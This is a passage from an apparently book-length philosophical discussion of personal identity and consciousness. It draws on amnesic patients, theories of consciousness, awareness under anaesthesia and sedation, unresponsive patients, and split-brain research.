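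The minimal self also lasts a little longer than Gallagher's definition suggests. Zahavi draws on the German philosopher Edmund Husserl's analysis of hearing a melody. If each moment of consciousness contained only the note sounding then, we would hear a series of notes but never a tune. So each moment must also retain the notes just past and anticipate the next. Zahavi adds that each moment retains the experience of hearing those notes too, and that this connects the stream of consciousness without a self outside it.

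Slors and Jongepier (2014), in *Mineness without Minimal Selves*, deny that anything inside a single experience makes it feel like your own. They compare this feeling to the Mona Lisa's smile, which you see when you look at her eyes but which fades when you look at her mouth. Likewise, if you look for the sense that a thought is yours, you find only the thought. They argue that a thought is yours because it fits a background of other perceptions, memories, beliefs, habits and bodily feelings, which they call an embodied biography. A sudden thought, for example, may be yours because it connects with a problem you have been working on for days. You don't notice the fit because attention mostly serves to sort out conflicting information, and here nothing conflicts.

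Fit with a biography explains how a future pain can be yours, which the minimal self does not. You dread next week's visit to the dentist because you expect the pain to be yours, but a feature of your present experience can't by itself connect you with a pain that comes after several nights' sleep. Fit with a biography can't be the whole explanation either, because an infant's first pain belongs to somebody even though the infant has almost no biography.

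Even if every experience has a first-person character, that may not tell us how many subjects there are. In earlier work that Krueger quotes, Zahavi described this character as an empty form of individuality that all subjects share. Krueger asks how a form common to everyone could make an experience mine and not yours. Particular perceptions and thoughts could fill in the form, but they keep changing, so he concludes that Zahavi's view supports only a succession of short-lived minimal selves. He borrows an image from the seventh-century Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, in which people see a candle's steady light and mistakenly think the flame is the same from moment to moment.

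Higgins (2020), in *The We in Me*, holds that this first-person character is not anonymous and distinguishes one experiential life from another. In one sense it clearly does, since Ann feels her own headache and not the stranger's, but the stranger could say the same about her own headache. Zahavi's example of the frog and the banana has the same weakness as an argument about how many subjects there are, because he compares your experiences with someone else's and so already assumes two subjects.

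Zuboff, Zahavi and Krueger all start from the first-person character of experience, but they reach different conclusions about how many subjects there are. Zuboff infers a single subject shared by everybody, Zahavi roughly one for each stream of consciousness, and Krueger one for each passing episode. Choosing between these views therefore requires more than first-person character.

Zahavi also faces the bridge problem, since sleep leaves a gap in the stream. He answers that the gap appears only to an outside observer. From the first-person perspective, linking up with an embarrassment from yesterday is no different from linking up with one from this morning, and any experience I live through in the first person is by definition mine. This helps with Ann's sleep, because she can link up with yesterday afternoon, but it doesn't help with the quarrel, because she can't link up with that. Zahavi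 concedes the general point that forgetfulness and unconsciousness show the limits of what an experiential self can explain, and that such a self may not last a whole human life. He says that when we hold someone responsible for a deed he has forgotten, we rely on some other kind of identity.

### What nine patients lost and kept

Reports on amnesic patients usually identify them by initials or a first name. The table leaves out how researchers tested the patients, which affects how much can be concluded from each case.

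| Patient | What happened | What the patient lost | What the patient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953 | New memories of facts and events, and much of his memory for particular earlier events | Intelligence, humour, older facts, the ability to learn skills |
| K.C. | Motorcycle accident in 1981, aged 30 | All episodic memory, from before and after the accident | Most facts learned before it, including facts about himself |
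| B. | Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1926 | Reportedly, anything more than about two seconds old | Memories of his life before the poisoning |
| Clive Wearing | Brain infection in 1985 | New memories within seconds, and most memories of past events | Speech, musical skill, love for his wife |
| David | Brain infection | Nearly every event and person in his life, and new memories after about 45 seconds | Emotions, preferences, purposeful action |
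| D.B. | Heart stopped, starving the brain of oxygen | All episodic memory and many facts | Knowledge of his own character |
| W.J. | Head injury as a first-year student | For a while, events of about the past half-year | Older memories, up-to-date knowledge of her character |
| Jon | Oxygen shortage in infancy | Most memory for events, from childhood on | Ability to learn facts, normal schooling |
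| R.B. | A car hit him when he was 43 | For a while, the feeling that his memories were his | The remembered scenes, with their times and places |

David is the clearest test of the claim that a subject needs a life story. The neurologist Antonio Damasio checked him for the ordinary signs of consciousness, such as wakefulness, background emotion and purposeful behaviour, and found them all. Krueger argues that David therefore has a minimal self, although he can no longer construct a narrative one. Krueger considers the reply that David might still tell himself tiny stories, such as one about the door he opened ten seconds ago, but finds it strained. The reply also fails to defend the strongest version of the claim, because having a story that small is hardly different from having an experience.

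Over several days, Damasio arranged for one member of staff to be pleasant to David, one to be neutral and one to be disagreeable. David didn't remember meeting any of them, but when Damasio showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for help, he usually chose the one who had been kind. H.M. similarly kept a skill. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had tried before. These are psychological links between a patient at different times that aren't part of any life story.

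B.'s case, as reported, is more extreme. The German psychiatrist Gustav Störring, who observed and questioned him, reported a memory span of about two seconds. Husserl's analysis implies that a man with that span could hear one note give way to the next but could not follow the tune. Other doctors who examined B. disputed the diagnosis, and some suspected that the cause was psychological or that he was pretending, so no conclusion should rest on his case alone.

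Clive Wearing, an English musicologist, kept a diary in which he wrote that he was now awake for the first time. A few minutes later he would cross this out, because he was only now really awake, and write it again. He recognised the handwriting as his own but denied that he had been conscious when he wrote the words. He could still play the piano and conduct, and he greeted his wife with joy each time she came into the room.

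Wearing's diary is a problem for Zahavi's answer about gaps. He had been awake and writing all day, but from his first-person perspective a long gap had just ended. Goodwin's drinkers made the same mistake about the film. If hours of experience can be missing from the first-person perspective, we can't use it to determine when a subject began.

### Knowing your character without your past

*The sense of diachronic personal identity* (Klein, 2012) describes D.B., who at 79 could not recall a single thing he had ever done. Researchers asked him on two occasions to judge which personality traits described him, and asked his daughter, with whom he lived, to rate him on the same list. His answers were consistent with each other and with hers. His knowledge of ordinary facts was much patchier. He knew where he was born and which high school he had attended, but not the year of his birth or the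 name of any childhood friend. He also thought that the British had discovered America in 1812.

Klein and his colleagues also found that D.B. could not describe his daughter's character accurately. This makes her agreement with his description of himself stronger evidence that he knew his own character. Most people call themselves kind and honest, and a daughter may agree out of politeness, but if D.B. had just been picking pleasant adjectives, he should have described her about as well as himself.

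W.J.'s case shows that such knowledge can be recent. While she had amnesia, researchers gave her ordinary words and asked what event in her life each one brought to mind, and she recalled very little from her months at college. They also asked her to describe what she was like at college. Her description closely matched the one she gave a few weeks later, when her memories had returned, and both differed from how she described herself in high school. So she knew what sort of person she had become, though she could not recall the events during which she changed. K.C. had also changed after his accident. The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving found that K.C.'s description of himself matched his mother's description of him after the accident, but not her description of him before it.

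Klein explains this by proposing that the brain keeps summaries of a person's traits, such as "usually stubborn", in a separate store. We consult the summary instead of searching through every occasion on which we were stubborn. He thinks this store could support a sense of being the same person over time in people who have lost their episodic memory. He quotes the Earl of Shaftesbury, who wrote in 1698, "what matter for memory?", and was content to lose himself every hour as long as he kept his outlook.

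Shaftesbury was expressing an attitude, and Klein measured a sense of identity. D.B. could know that he was stubborn and still be wrong in feeling that he had always been D.B. The ratings do show that one important part of a self-conception, knowledge of one's own traits, survives without the remembered scenes from which, on most narrative theories, people build it.

The same distinction matters for Ann. If someone had asked her at 1 am whether she was stubborn, her answer would have drawn on the same summary as her answer at 9, so her picture of herself probably changed much less overnight than her diary suggests.

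### One capacity at a time

The claim that you need memory to have a self is too vague to test, so in 2012 the American philosopher Carl Craver, who worked with K.C., proposed replacing it with a set of precise claims. Each would be a claim that episodic memory is necessary for a particular capacity, such as knowing one's own character or caring about one's future. Researchers could then look for a person who lacks episodic memory but has that capacity. Finding one would show that the claim is false, but it survives for now if patients without episodic memory keep turning out to lack the capacity too.

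The cases of D.B., W.J. and K.C. refute the claim that people need episodic memory to know their own character. K.C.'s case is also evidence against the claim that people need it to understand other minds. In 2007, Shayna Rosenbaum, Tulving and colleagues gave him and another amnesic man tests such as working out what someone falsely believes or spotting a tactless remark. Both performed as well as healthy people.

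The future is a more interesting case. When Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day, he said that his mind was blank. It would be natural to conclude that he couldn't care about his future. Donna Kwan, Craver and colleagues tested this by asking him to choose between a smaller imaginary sum now and a larger one later. Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

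where A is the later sum, D is the delay, V is what the person would take now instead, and k measures impatience. With k at 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth 100 / (1 + 1), or $50 today. Someone for whom the future meant nothing would have an enormous k and take almost any sum now. K.C.'s choices followed the usual curve and were within the normal range. He valued later money much as other people do, although he couldn't imagine himself spending it.

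People with amnesia can also still make moral judgments, though two studies from 2016 differ on how amnesia affects those judgments. Craver, Rosenbaum and colleagues gave people with amnesia dilemmas like the footbridge case and found that they judged them much as healthy people did. A team in London reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus rejected harmful actions more often than other people.

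Episodic memory may well be necessary for building coherent stories, the capacity narrative theorists care about most. When researchers asked K.C. to retell fairy tales and Bible stories he had known since childhood, he gave the gist and few details, though he could recognise details he had left out. Gallagher describes a boy with brain damage from birth and severe episodic amnesia who could not grasp how much time had passed, put events in sequence, or mark where a story began and ended.

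The boy's case doesn't separate loss of memory from loss of the sense of time. In 2018 Nazim Keven, Craver and colleagues found that people with amnesia told coherent stories from a series of pictures. So K.C. and patients like him probably still know how to tell a story. But they lack events to put in it, which is as serious for a life story as not knowing how to tell one.

Some capacities need episodic memory by definition. Someone who has forgotten insulting a friend cannot recall it from the inside, so she cannot feel the particular remorse that comes with recalling it. She can still be sorry on learning what she did. K.C. could also react strongly to bad news. Each time people told him about the attacks of 11 September 2001, he was as shocked as if he were hearing of them for the first time, but he could not stay shocked. If he had insulted a friend, he could have apologised sincerely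 every day without ever getting beyond the apology. Ann has to rely on other people to tell her what she did, as K.C. did, but they have to tell her only once.

H.M. seems to have felt the lack of this. In a conversation that his doctors recorded in the 1960s, he broke off to ask, "Have I done or said anything amiss?" The present moment was clear to him, but he worried about the moments before it. He was holding himself to account, which is a large part of what Locke meant by a person, even though he couldn't remember whether he had behaved badly.

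### Memories that did not feel his own

Unlike the other patients, R.B. had his memories. He could picture his friends in the study lounge at MIT and say when and where the scene took place. He just didn't feel that it had happened to him. He said he never really doubted that it was part of his life, because the memories formed a pattern that led up to the present, but it felt as though he were imagining something his parents had described from their own college days. Remembering a family holiday, he said, was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation."

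Stanley Klein and the philosopher Shaun Nichols published the case in 2012. They concluded that episodic memory has two separable parts, the content and a tag that marks it as mine, and that R.B. had lost the tag. Reid and Butler both trusted the sense that it was *I* who did what I remember. If that sense is only a by-product of how our brains happen to store events, philosophers may have given memory too much importance. Klein and Nichols also argued that anyone who relies on quasi-memory must say whether it includes the tag.

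Roache replies in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* that R.B. described his memories as feeling like imagining, rather than as ordinary memories with one thing missing. When he said the scene "was not my memory", he could have meant that it was not *his*, as Klein and Nichols assumed, or that it did not feel like a *memory*. Other things he said fit the second meaning better.

Roache sees a difficulty with her reading, because memories and imaginings can feel identical. The neurologist Oliver Sacks clearly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the war, but his brother told him that they had both been away and had read about it in a letter. Roache suggests that R.B.'s memories may have felt like *new* imaginings, since the signs that the mind made something up tend to fade with time. She compares this with people who recall a tune and believe they are composing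 it, as a judge decided George Harrison had done with "My Sweet Lord".

A report that something does not feel like mine may also have more than one cause. Gallagher quotes a patient with schizophrenia who said that some of her thoughts came from a man called Chris. Gallagher distinguishes the sense of ownership, that I am the one undergoing an experience, from the sense of agency, that I am producing it. When a doctor lifts my arm, I feel that my arm is moving but that I am not moving it. The patient's thoughts occurred in her own mind, but she had lost the sense of producing them. Roache notes that, on the leading account, such patients have an additional, abnormal kind of experience, and suggests that something may likewise have been added to R.B.'s memories rather than taken away.

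Her last argument is more ambitious. She says episodic memory is a way of knowing about one's past without having to work it out. Someone whose memories never felt like memories would always have to infer, as R.B. did, which scenes had really happened, so he would not have episodic memory. Memory can therefore sometimes lack this feeling, but it cannot always lack it. This seems right about how we use the word "memory", but it seems a smaller problem for Klein and Nichols than she supposes, because they could drop the word and say that traces of the past might have reached us without any sense of whose past it was.

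Roache's stronger argument is that memory theories of identity never required memories to feel like one's own. They require the right kind of link, which R.B. had, since his picture of the beach depended on his having been there. If Klein and Nichols had read the case correctly, it would even support Parfit, who held that the belief "this happened to me" can be separated from the rest of a memory. On either reading, the case is a reason not to infer who had an experience from how it feels to recall it, since R.B. felt like a stranger to a childhood he had lived. Sacks's false memory is another reason, because he felt sure that he had seen the bomb when he had not.

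### What one patient can prove

One well-studied patient can refute the claim that a kind of memory is necessary for some capacity, because such a claim allows no exceptions. But the patient must have lost that memory completely, and H.M. and Jon both seem to have kept some memory for events. The patient must also really have the capacity, which is why the comparison with D.B.'s daughter matters.

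Episodic memory might also be necessary for developing a sense of self but not for keeping one. K.C. had thirty years of normal memory before his accident, and perhaps his sense of who he was depended on them. Roache makes a similar point about R.B., who had forty-three years of ordinary memory before a short period of abnormal memory. Jon's case is the best reply, because he had little episodic memory even as a child. A brain scan showed that his hippocampi were about half the usual size, probably since infancy. His parents noticed as he grew up that he couldn't tell them what he had done that day, yet he learned to read, went to ordinary schools and built up a normal knowledge of the world and of himself. His case shows that a person can develop with very little episodic memory, but since he does remember a few events, it doesn't show that a person can develop with none.

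These patients make it very hard to believe the strongest claim, that having experiences requires a life story, since Clive Wearing and David plainly had experiences. They also weaken the claim that being a person requires one, as long as its defenders say what a person must be able to do. H.M. worried about his conduct, and K.C. could weigh a reward now against a larger one later. A theorist can always answer that these men had an implicit story, but then neither amnesia nor anything else could count against the theory.

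Evidence from patients can't show how many subjects of experience there are. D.B. described himself the same way on two days, but an exact duplicate of D.B. would have given the same answers, and nobody would take that as proof that the two men were one. A believer in souls, an animalist, Galen Strawson and Zuboff would all predict the same ratings. Craver's method tests what a human being can do without episodic memory. It can't show whether the K.C. who climbed onto the motorcycle and the K.C. who came home from hospital were one person with a changed character or two persons in one living body.

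Ann at 1 am could do everything K.C. could and several things he couldn't, such as recalling the day she lent the money and imagining Friday, when she will get it back. She remembered her life story throughout, which is why she was angry with this friend and no one else. She was also acting out small stories of the kind Velleman describes, though she would lose track of any that lasted much more than ten minutes. If H.M. was still a person for the fifty-five years he lived after his operation, Ann must have been one during her three hours without new memories.

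In the morning, Ann's story jumps from opening a bottle to a headache. Slors and Jongepier think that every event in a life has a place on the timeline of one body's movements, whether the person remembers it, forgets it or gets it wrong. Most people wake up where they fell asleep and carry on. Those who wake up somewhere else fill in the missing part from what others tell them or by guessing, as the salesman in Las Vegas had to. On this view, the quarrel belongs between the bottle and the headache even if Ann never hears about it, because her body was in the room, shouting, and then went home to bed. A narrative theorist who gives this answer is using her body to determine whose story the quarrel belongs to.

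## Whether a mind needs higher brain functions: sedation, anaesthesia and brain damage

If Ann's body determines whose quarrel it was, her brain is presumably the part that matters. Many people would narrow this to the brain's higher functions, but that confuses what a creature needs in order to have any experience with what makes one mind distinct from another. Knowing that every fire needs oxygen doesn't help anyone decide whether a blaze in the kitchen and a blaze in the garage are one fire or two. For that, one would check whether the flames connect.

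### What four theories require

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents herself as being in it. So for Ann to consciously see her friend's face redden, another state in her brain has to represent that she is seeing it. David Rosenthal, an American philosopher who defends this view, thinks this second state is usually a thought she doesn't notice having.

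According to global workspace theory, the brain processes many things at once without awareness. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it so widely that speech, planning and memory can all use it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues expect each broadcast to start with a sudden burst of activity, which they call ignition, and to rely heavily on the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

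The Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks experience requires much less. Signals from the eyes pass forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second, and in his recurrent-processing theory, experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This exchange can happen within the sensory areas, without attention, self-awareness or speech. Integrated information theory, which the Italian neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies experience with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Tononi and his colleagues think the relevant network is mostly towards the back of the cortex.

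None of these theories requires long-term memory. The hippocampus can fail to store information even if the workspace makes it available. At 1 am Ann uses what she sees and hears to argue her case, so her brain is evidently still broadcasting this information.

Higher-order theories leave a little more room for doubt, because alcohol weakens people's awareness of their own thoughts. In 2009 the American psychologist Michael Sayette and two colleagues gave 54 men alcohol or a placebo and asked them to read from *War and Peace*. When a signal interrupted them, the drinkers were about twice as likely to say their minds had wandered, but they were no more likely to catch themselves wandering. Rosenthal could reply that thoughts can be conscious without the further step of noticing them. If Ann had lost even the unnoticed monitoring that these theories require, a higher-order theorist would have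 to say that she shouted without feeling anything, which is hard to believe when she can tell everyone in the room that she is furious.

The table sets out what each theory implies for three people.

| Theory | Ann at 1 am | A sedated patient who obeys a command and later forgets it | A patient who doesn't respond at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order | Conscious, unless drink has stopped the monitoring | Probably conscious | Conscious only if the monitoring continues |
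| Global workspace | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious only if the brain is still broadcasting something, such as a dream |
| Recurrent processing | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious if sensory areas still exchange signals, even if the patient could never report anything |
| Integrated information | Conscious | Conscious | Depends on how well the cortex still works as a whole |

### Putting two of the theories to the test

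Supporters of the workspace and integrated information theories agreed to a joint test, usually known as Cogitate, with neutral researchers collecting and analysing the data. Both sides wrote down beforehand which results would count against them. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

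The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of the participants and with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about whatever people saw. They also expected a burst of activity there both when a picture appeared and when it vanished, because a picture's disappearance changes what the viewer experiences. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but they found almost no sign there of which way the face was turned, though the viewers plainly saw it. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of two bursts.

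Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with each other for as long as the picture was shown. Some areas did stay active, although activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked how long the picture was shown. The synchrony was brief, which Ferrante and colleagues count as the most direct challenge to the theory.

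The failure at the front of the brain also counts against higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of an experience, but not against those on which it merely makes content held elsewhere conscious. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 article, argues that the test exposed a weakness in the measurements even more than in the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned follow-up in monkeys and mice.

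For Ann, the most important limit is that everyone in the experiment was wide awake and saw every picture clearly, so the researchers could compare one experience with another but not with the absence of experience. They also tested only where in the brain each theory locates experience, not the theory's mathematical core. The experiment therefore doesn't help settle whether a deeply sedated patient experiences anything.

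### Answering with one hand

General anaesthesia often includes a muscle relaxant, and a paralysed patient can't show that she is awake. In 1977 the British anaesthetist Michael Tunstall worked around this by inflating a tourniquet cuff on the patient's upper arm before injecting the relaxant. The drug didn't reach her hand, so he could ask her to squeeze his fingers. Anaesthetists call this the isolated forearm technique.

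*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of 1,131 adults under anaesthesia, of whom 393 (35%) responded to a request at some point before or during surgery. Some of the studies also asked patients afterwards what they remembered. In the groups for which the review lists both figures, 174 patients responded and 30 remembered something, so at least 144 responded to a request under anaesthesia and later had no memory of it.

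The 35% is not a good estimate of what happens in ordinary operations. Linassi and colleagues rated the quality of the studies as low, only seven of them were randomised trials, and many used light anaesthesia. Response rates ran from none of 68 patients in one study to all 12 in another. (In the study where nobody responded, five patients nevertheless remembered something, so a still hand does not prove an empty mind either.)

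The figures are lower in routine care. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers at six sites tested 260 patients just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve responded, and five of them squeezed a second time to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later could recall anything. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test with 338 people aged 18 to 40, an age group more likely to respond, and 37 responded. About half of the 37 signalled pain, according to Medical Brief. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) reports that nobody remembered the commands, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

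Lennertz and colleagues also played their patients nonsense, to check whether a squeeze might be a reflex to noise. Thirteen patients responded to the command and not to the nonsense, which suggests that some understood. But four responded only to the nonsense, so a movement is not necessarily an answer. Patients' ability to answer a further question about what they feel is better evidence, since a reflex to a voice would not distinguish between "squeeze if you can hear me" and "squeeze again if you are in pain".

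Far fewer patients remember being aware under anaesthesia. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* reports that staff in one large American hospital system flagged recall in seven of 647,009 general anaesthetics, or 1 in 92,429. This method misses many cases, and Graham (2017) puts the rate at one or two in a thousand when researchers interview patients properly. The response rate of 12 in 260 is still 23 to 46 times as high. Graham's explanation is that blocking memory takes a smaller dose of anaesthetic than removing consciousness, so at doses in between, patients experience things and forget them.

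Other patients have experiences unrelated to the operating theatre. Anaesthetists call a patient "connected" if she is aware of her surroundings and "disconnected" if she is conscious only of something internal, such as a dream. For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them at once. Most had been having experiences. In a similar study, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, 24 of 40 volunteers reported dreamlike experiences (4 of 11 after propofol, 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine and 5 of 11 after sevoflurane), though the researchers could interview only some of the volunteers who had become unresponsive.

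Brain scans of the 39 men showed less activity in the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), the cingulate cortex and the angular gyri when the men were unresponsive. The researchers call these regions fundamental for consciousness, but most of the unresponsive men were conscious, so the scans are better evidence about what keeps people in touch with their surroundings than about what lets them experience anything.

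### Pain that nobody remembers

Patients on midazolam can often still talk while forming few new memories. *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* argues that the drug impairs conscious memory far more than it impairs habits and other unconscious learning.

In 1993 the British anaesthetist Ian Russell tested midazolam with a strong painkiller, alfentanil, as a complete anaesthetic for major gynaecological surgery. He isolated one forearm and spoke to each woman by name through headphones. Lane (2020) reports in *The minimal self hypothesis* that 23 of the 32 women squeezed Russell's hand when he asked them to, and 20 squeezed again when he asked whether they were in pain. Only three remembered anything. Russell stopped the study and said the drugs had produced general amnesia in most of the women.

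If he had relied on interviews the next day, the method would have looked like a success. Some research on midazolam has the same weakness. In *A study of patient‐reported pain during bone marrow aspiration and biopsy*, patients reported pain in every procedure under local anaesthetic alone, but in only 29.1% of those with added midazolam. The patients given midazolam may have hurt less because they were calm, or they may have hurt just as much and forgotten before they were asked. *Dexmedetomidine versus Midazolam in Procedural Sedation* reports that midazolam can even increase the perception of pain. The difference could also come partly from the choice of patients, since doctors gave local anaesthetic alone to people whose illnesses ruled out midazolam.

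Midazolam does not reliably cause forgetting either. Many of the children in *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children* forgot their dental treatment, but others could describe it in detail, including the discomfort.

Dennett had imagined something close to Russell's operation in a 1978 essay on whether a computer could feel pain. In the 1940s some doctors used curare, a paralysing drug, as if it were an anaesthetic, and patients complained afterwards that they had felt everything. Dennett asked readers to suppose that doctors added a second drug that had no effect until the operation was over and then erased the memory of it. The patients would wake up calm and without complaint. Would you agree to have surgery this way?

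Most people would refuse, surely because the operation would hurt. Dennett cared less about that reaction than about making us doubt that we know what anaesthetics do. He later argued that within a fraction of a second there may be no fact about whether a person experienced something and forgot it or never experienced it. That may be right over such a short time, but it doesn't apply to Russell's patients, who signalled their pain while it lasted, or to Ann, who argued for three hours.

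Propofol may work a little like Dennett's second drug. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* found that propofol anaesthesia weakened people's memory of things they had learned before the injection, perhaps as much as 30 to 60 minutes before.

Nobody seriously doubts that a patient who winced and then forgot it was in pain, but people disagree about how much such pain matters. Much of the harm of an agonising operation comes later, in nightmares, dread of hospitals and the memory itself, and amnesia can spare the patient some of that. A trial of colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a flexible tube, shows how far people judge by memory. In 2003 Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman reported that, for half of 682 patients, the tube was left in place for a short extra time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before.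 These patients had more discomfort in total, but they remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to come back for another. The longer procedure was better for them if we go by what they remembered but worse if we add up what they felt.

One of Parfit's cases supports counting what people feel. You wake in a hospital where surgeons perform an operation without anaesthetic, because they need the patient's help, and then make the patient forget it. The nurse can't remember whether you had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. Parfit would much rather have suffered the ten hours yesterday, and most readers agree. People usually cite this as evidence that we care more about future pain than past pain. But it also shows that forgetting doesn't make pain harmless, since you would dread the coming hour even though you know you won't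 remember it.

A defender of memory could answer that the dread is a mistake, like fear of the dark. But the mistake would then be very widespread, and anaesthetists would share it, because they add painkillers to sedatives even when they expect the patient to forget. Amnesia may reduce a pain's effect on the rest of a life, which is a good reason to give midazolam with an effective painkiller, but not in place of one. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, a paper from October 2026, takes a similar line on safety. It separates the depth of an anaesthetic, which decides whether there is an experience, from whether the brain can then store and retrieve that experience.

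Forgetting could also be incomplete, leaving the patient with a fear she can't explain. Kerssens looked for such hidden traces by playing the names of fruits and colours to 41 anaesthetised patients and birdsong to another 41, while a monitor tracked how deeply they were under. Later, the patients were asked to name the first fruits and colours that came to mind. Those who had heard the words gave an average of 2.10 of them, and those who had heard birdsong gave 1.98, a difference easily explained by chance. At that depth the patients apparently kept no trace of the words, though neutral words are a weak test of whether pain leaves one.

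### Unresponsive patients and children without a cortex

Some people with brain injuries sleep, wake and open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Doctors used to call this the vegetative state and now often call it unresponsive wakefulness. Lane reports that about 40% of patients with such disorders receive the wrong diagnosis. He mentions Martin Pistorius, who fell ill at 12 and lost all awareness within months. Pistorius began to recover consciousness at about 16 and had fully regained it by 19, but nobody noticed until he was 25.

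Brain scans can find some of these people. In 2024 an international team led by Yelena Bodien tested 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside. The researchers asked them to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while a scanner or scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Sixty patients, one in four, showed the activity expected of someone following the instructions. So they had experience as well as the higher functions of understanding and intention, but could not act on them.

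Lane wants to know whether a more basic self, the minimal self, is there before consciousness returns. His stand-in for it is the brain's reaction to the patient's own name in a familiar voice. In a study of 11 patients, two unresponsive people whose brains reacted strongly to their names had become minimally conscious three months later. In another group of 11, researchers compared the brain's responses to questions about the patient, such as "Have you ever been to Missouri?", with its responses to questions of plain fact. The two patients whose responses differed most had recovered after two months. The largest study had 66 patients, 39 of them unresponsive. In 16 of the 39, the reaction to the name spread beyond the first area of the cortex to process sound, and 12 of those 16 regained at least minimal consciousness within a year.

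Lane concludes that a self may be necessary for consciousness and can exist without it. If a self is necessary, nobody should recover consciousness without first reacting to their name, so patients who did would be evidence against his view. The studies mainly report that people who reacted tended to recover, and a simpler explanation is that their brains had less damage. Lane admits that his conclusion doesn't follow strictly from the evidence, that some of the patients may already have been conscious, and that a brain may react to a name only because it has heard it so often. It is also unclear what would be left of the minimal self in a patient who experiences nothing, since Zahavi treats it as a feature of experience.

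Björn Merker, a Swedish neuroscientist, argued in 2007 that people may not need the cortex for experience. He studied children with hydranencephaly, in which damage before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres and fluid fills the space. He spent a week with five such children and their families on a trip to Disney World. The children, aged ten months to five years, were awake and alert. They smiled and laughed, fussed when something upset them, and preferred some people, toys and tunes to others. Merker proposed that the upper brainstem, below the cerebrum, combines information about a creature's surroundings, body and needs, and that this is enough for a simple kind of experience.

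Merker's critics reply that many of these children keep some cortex, and that a smile could be a reflex that parents interpret as pleasure. Both points are fair. Adults who lose the same amount of cortex do not laugh at tunes, so the brainstem may also take on more functions when the damage comes early. Still, we usually judge that a baby feels things from its expressions, preferences and distress, and the children Merker described showed all three. If he is right, the four theories are mistaken at least about where in the brain experience arises, and a human being can be a subject of experience without any of the higher functions that make someone a person.

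None of this makes children with hydranencephaly harder to count. Each of the five children Merker observed at Disney World had a single set of likes and dislikes, and nobody there had reason to wonder whether two of them were the same subject.

### Cutting the connections

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Zuboff's concert example uses this operation. The patients seem remarkably normal afterwards, and the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry wondered what the callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he began with cats and monkeys, training them with one eye covered and then testing the other. He and Michael Gazzaniga later tested human patients.

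Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. If researchers flash the word "key" to the left of where a split-brain patient is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand picks out a key by touch from a group of hidden objects. Sperry concluded that such patients have two streams of consciousness running side by side.

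Yair Pinto, a Dutch psychologist, and his colleagues challenged this in 2017. They showed two split-brain patients shapes in various positions and asked whether and where one had appeared. The patients answered well for both sides, with either hand or in words. On the classic account, they should have been able to answer for the left side only with the left hand, and for the right side only with the right hand or in words. But they couldn't say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto's group took this to mean that perception had divided but consciousness had not.

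Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz objected that each hemisphere may get some information about both sides through pathways the surgeons left intact. One hemisphere can also pick up cues from movements the other causes, such as a glance or a twitch. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review from 2020, researchers from the rival camps agreed that the evidence was insufficient to say whether consciousness splits, and suggested the answer might not be a simple yes or no.

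Pinto's group reported two more experiments in 2023 in *Visual integration across fixation*. A patient did not automatically combine what appeared on the two sides but could do so deliberately, and was unaware that anything was missing. The group again concluded that the conscious mind stays whole while unconscious processing divides. In 2025 Michael Miller's laboratory in California reported on a patient whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of the callosum. That was enough to keep the hemispheres working together, so surgeons may have to cut almost all of the callosum to produce the classic effects.

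Neither unified action nor divided perception shows how many subjects there are. Two people in a three-legged race can move as one, and two hemispheres that share a body, a brainstem and decades of habits have far more to coordinate them. One person can also fail to compare two things she sees. Asking the patients doesn't help much either. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that they report no second personality, even when one hand reaches for clothes they don't want to wear. But their answers come from the hemisphere that speaks, which might not know about a second subject.

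Thomas Nagel suggested in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient. This resembles Parfit's view of the cases in the middle of his spectrum, but Nagel was writing about real patients.

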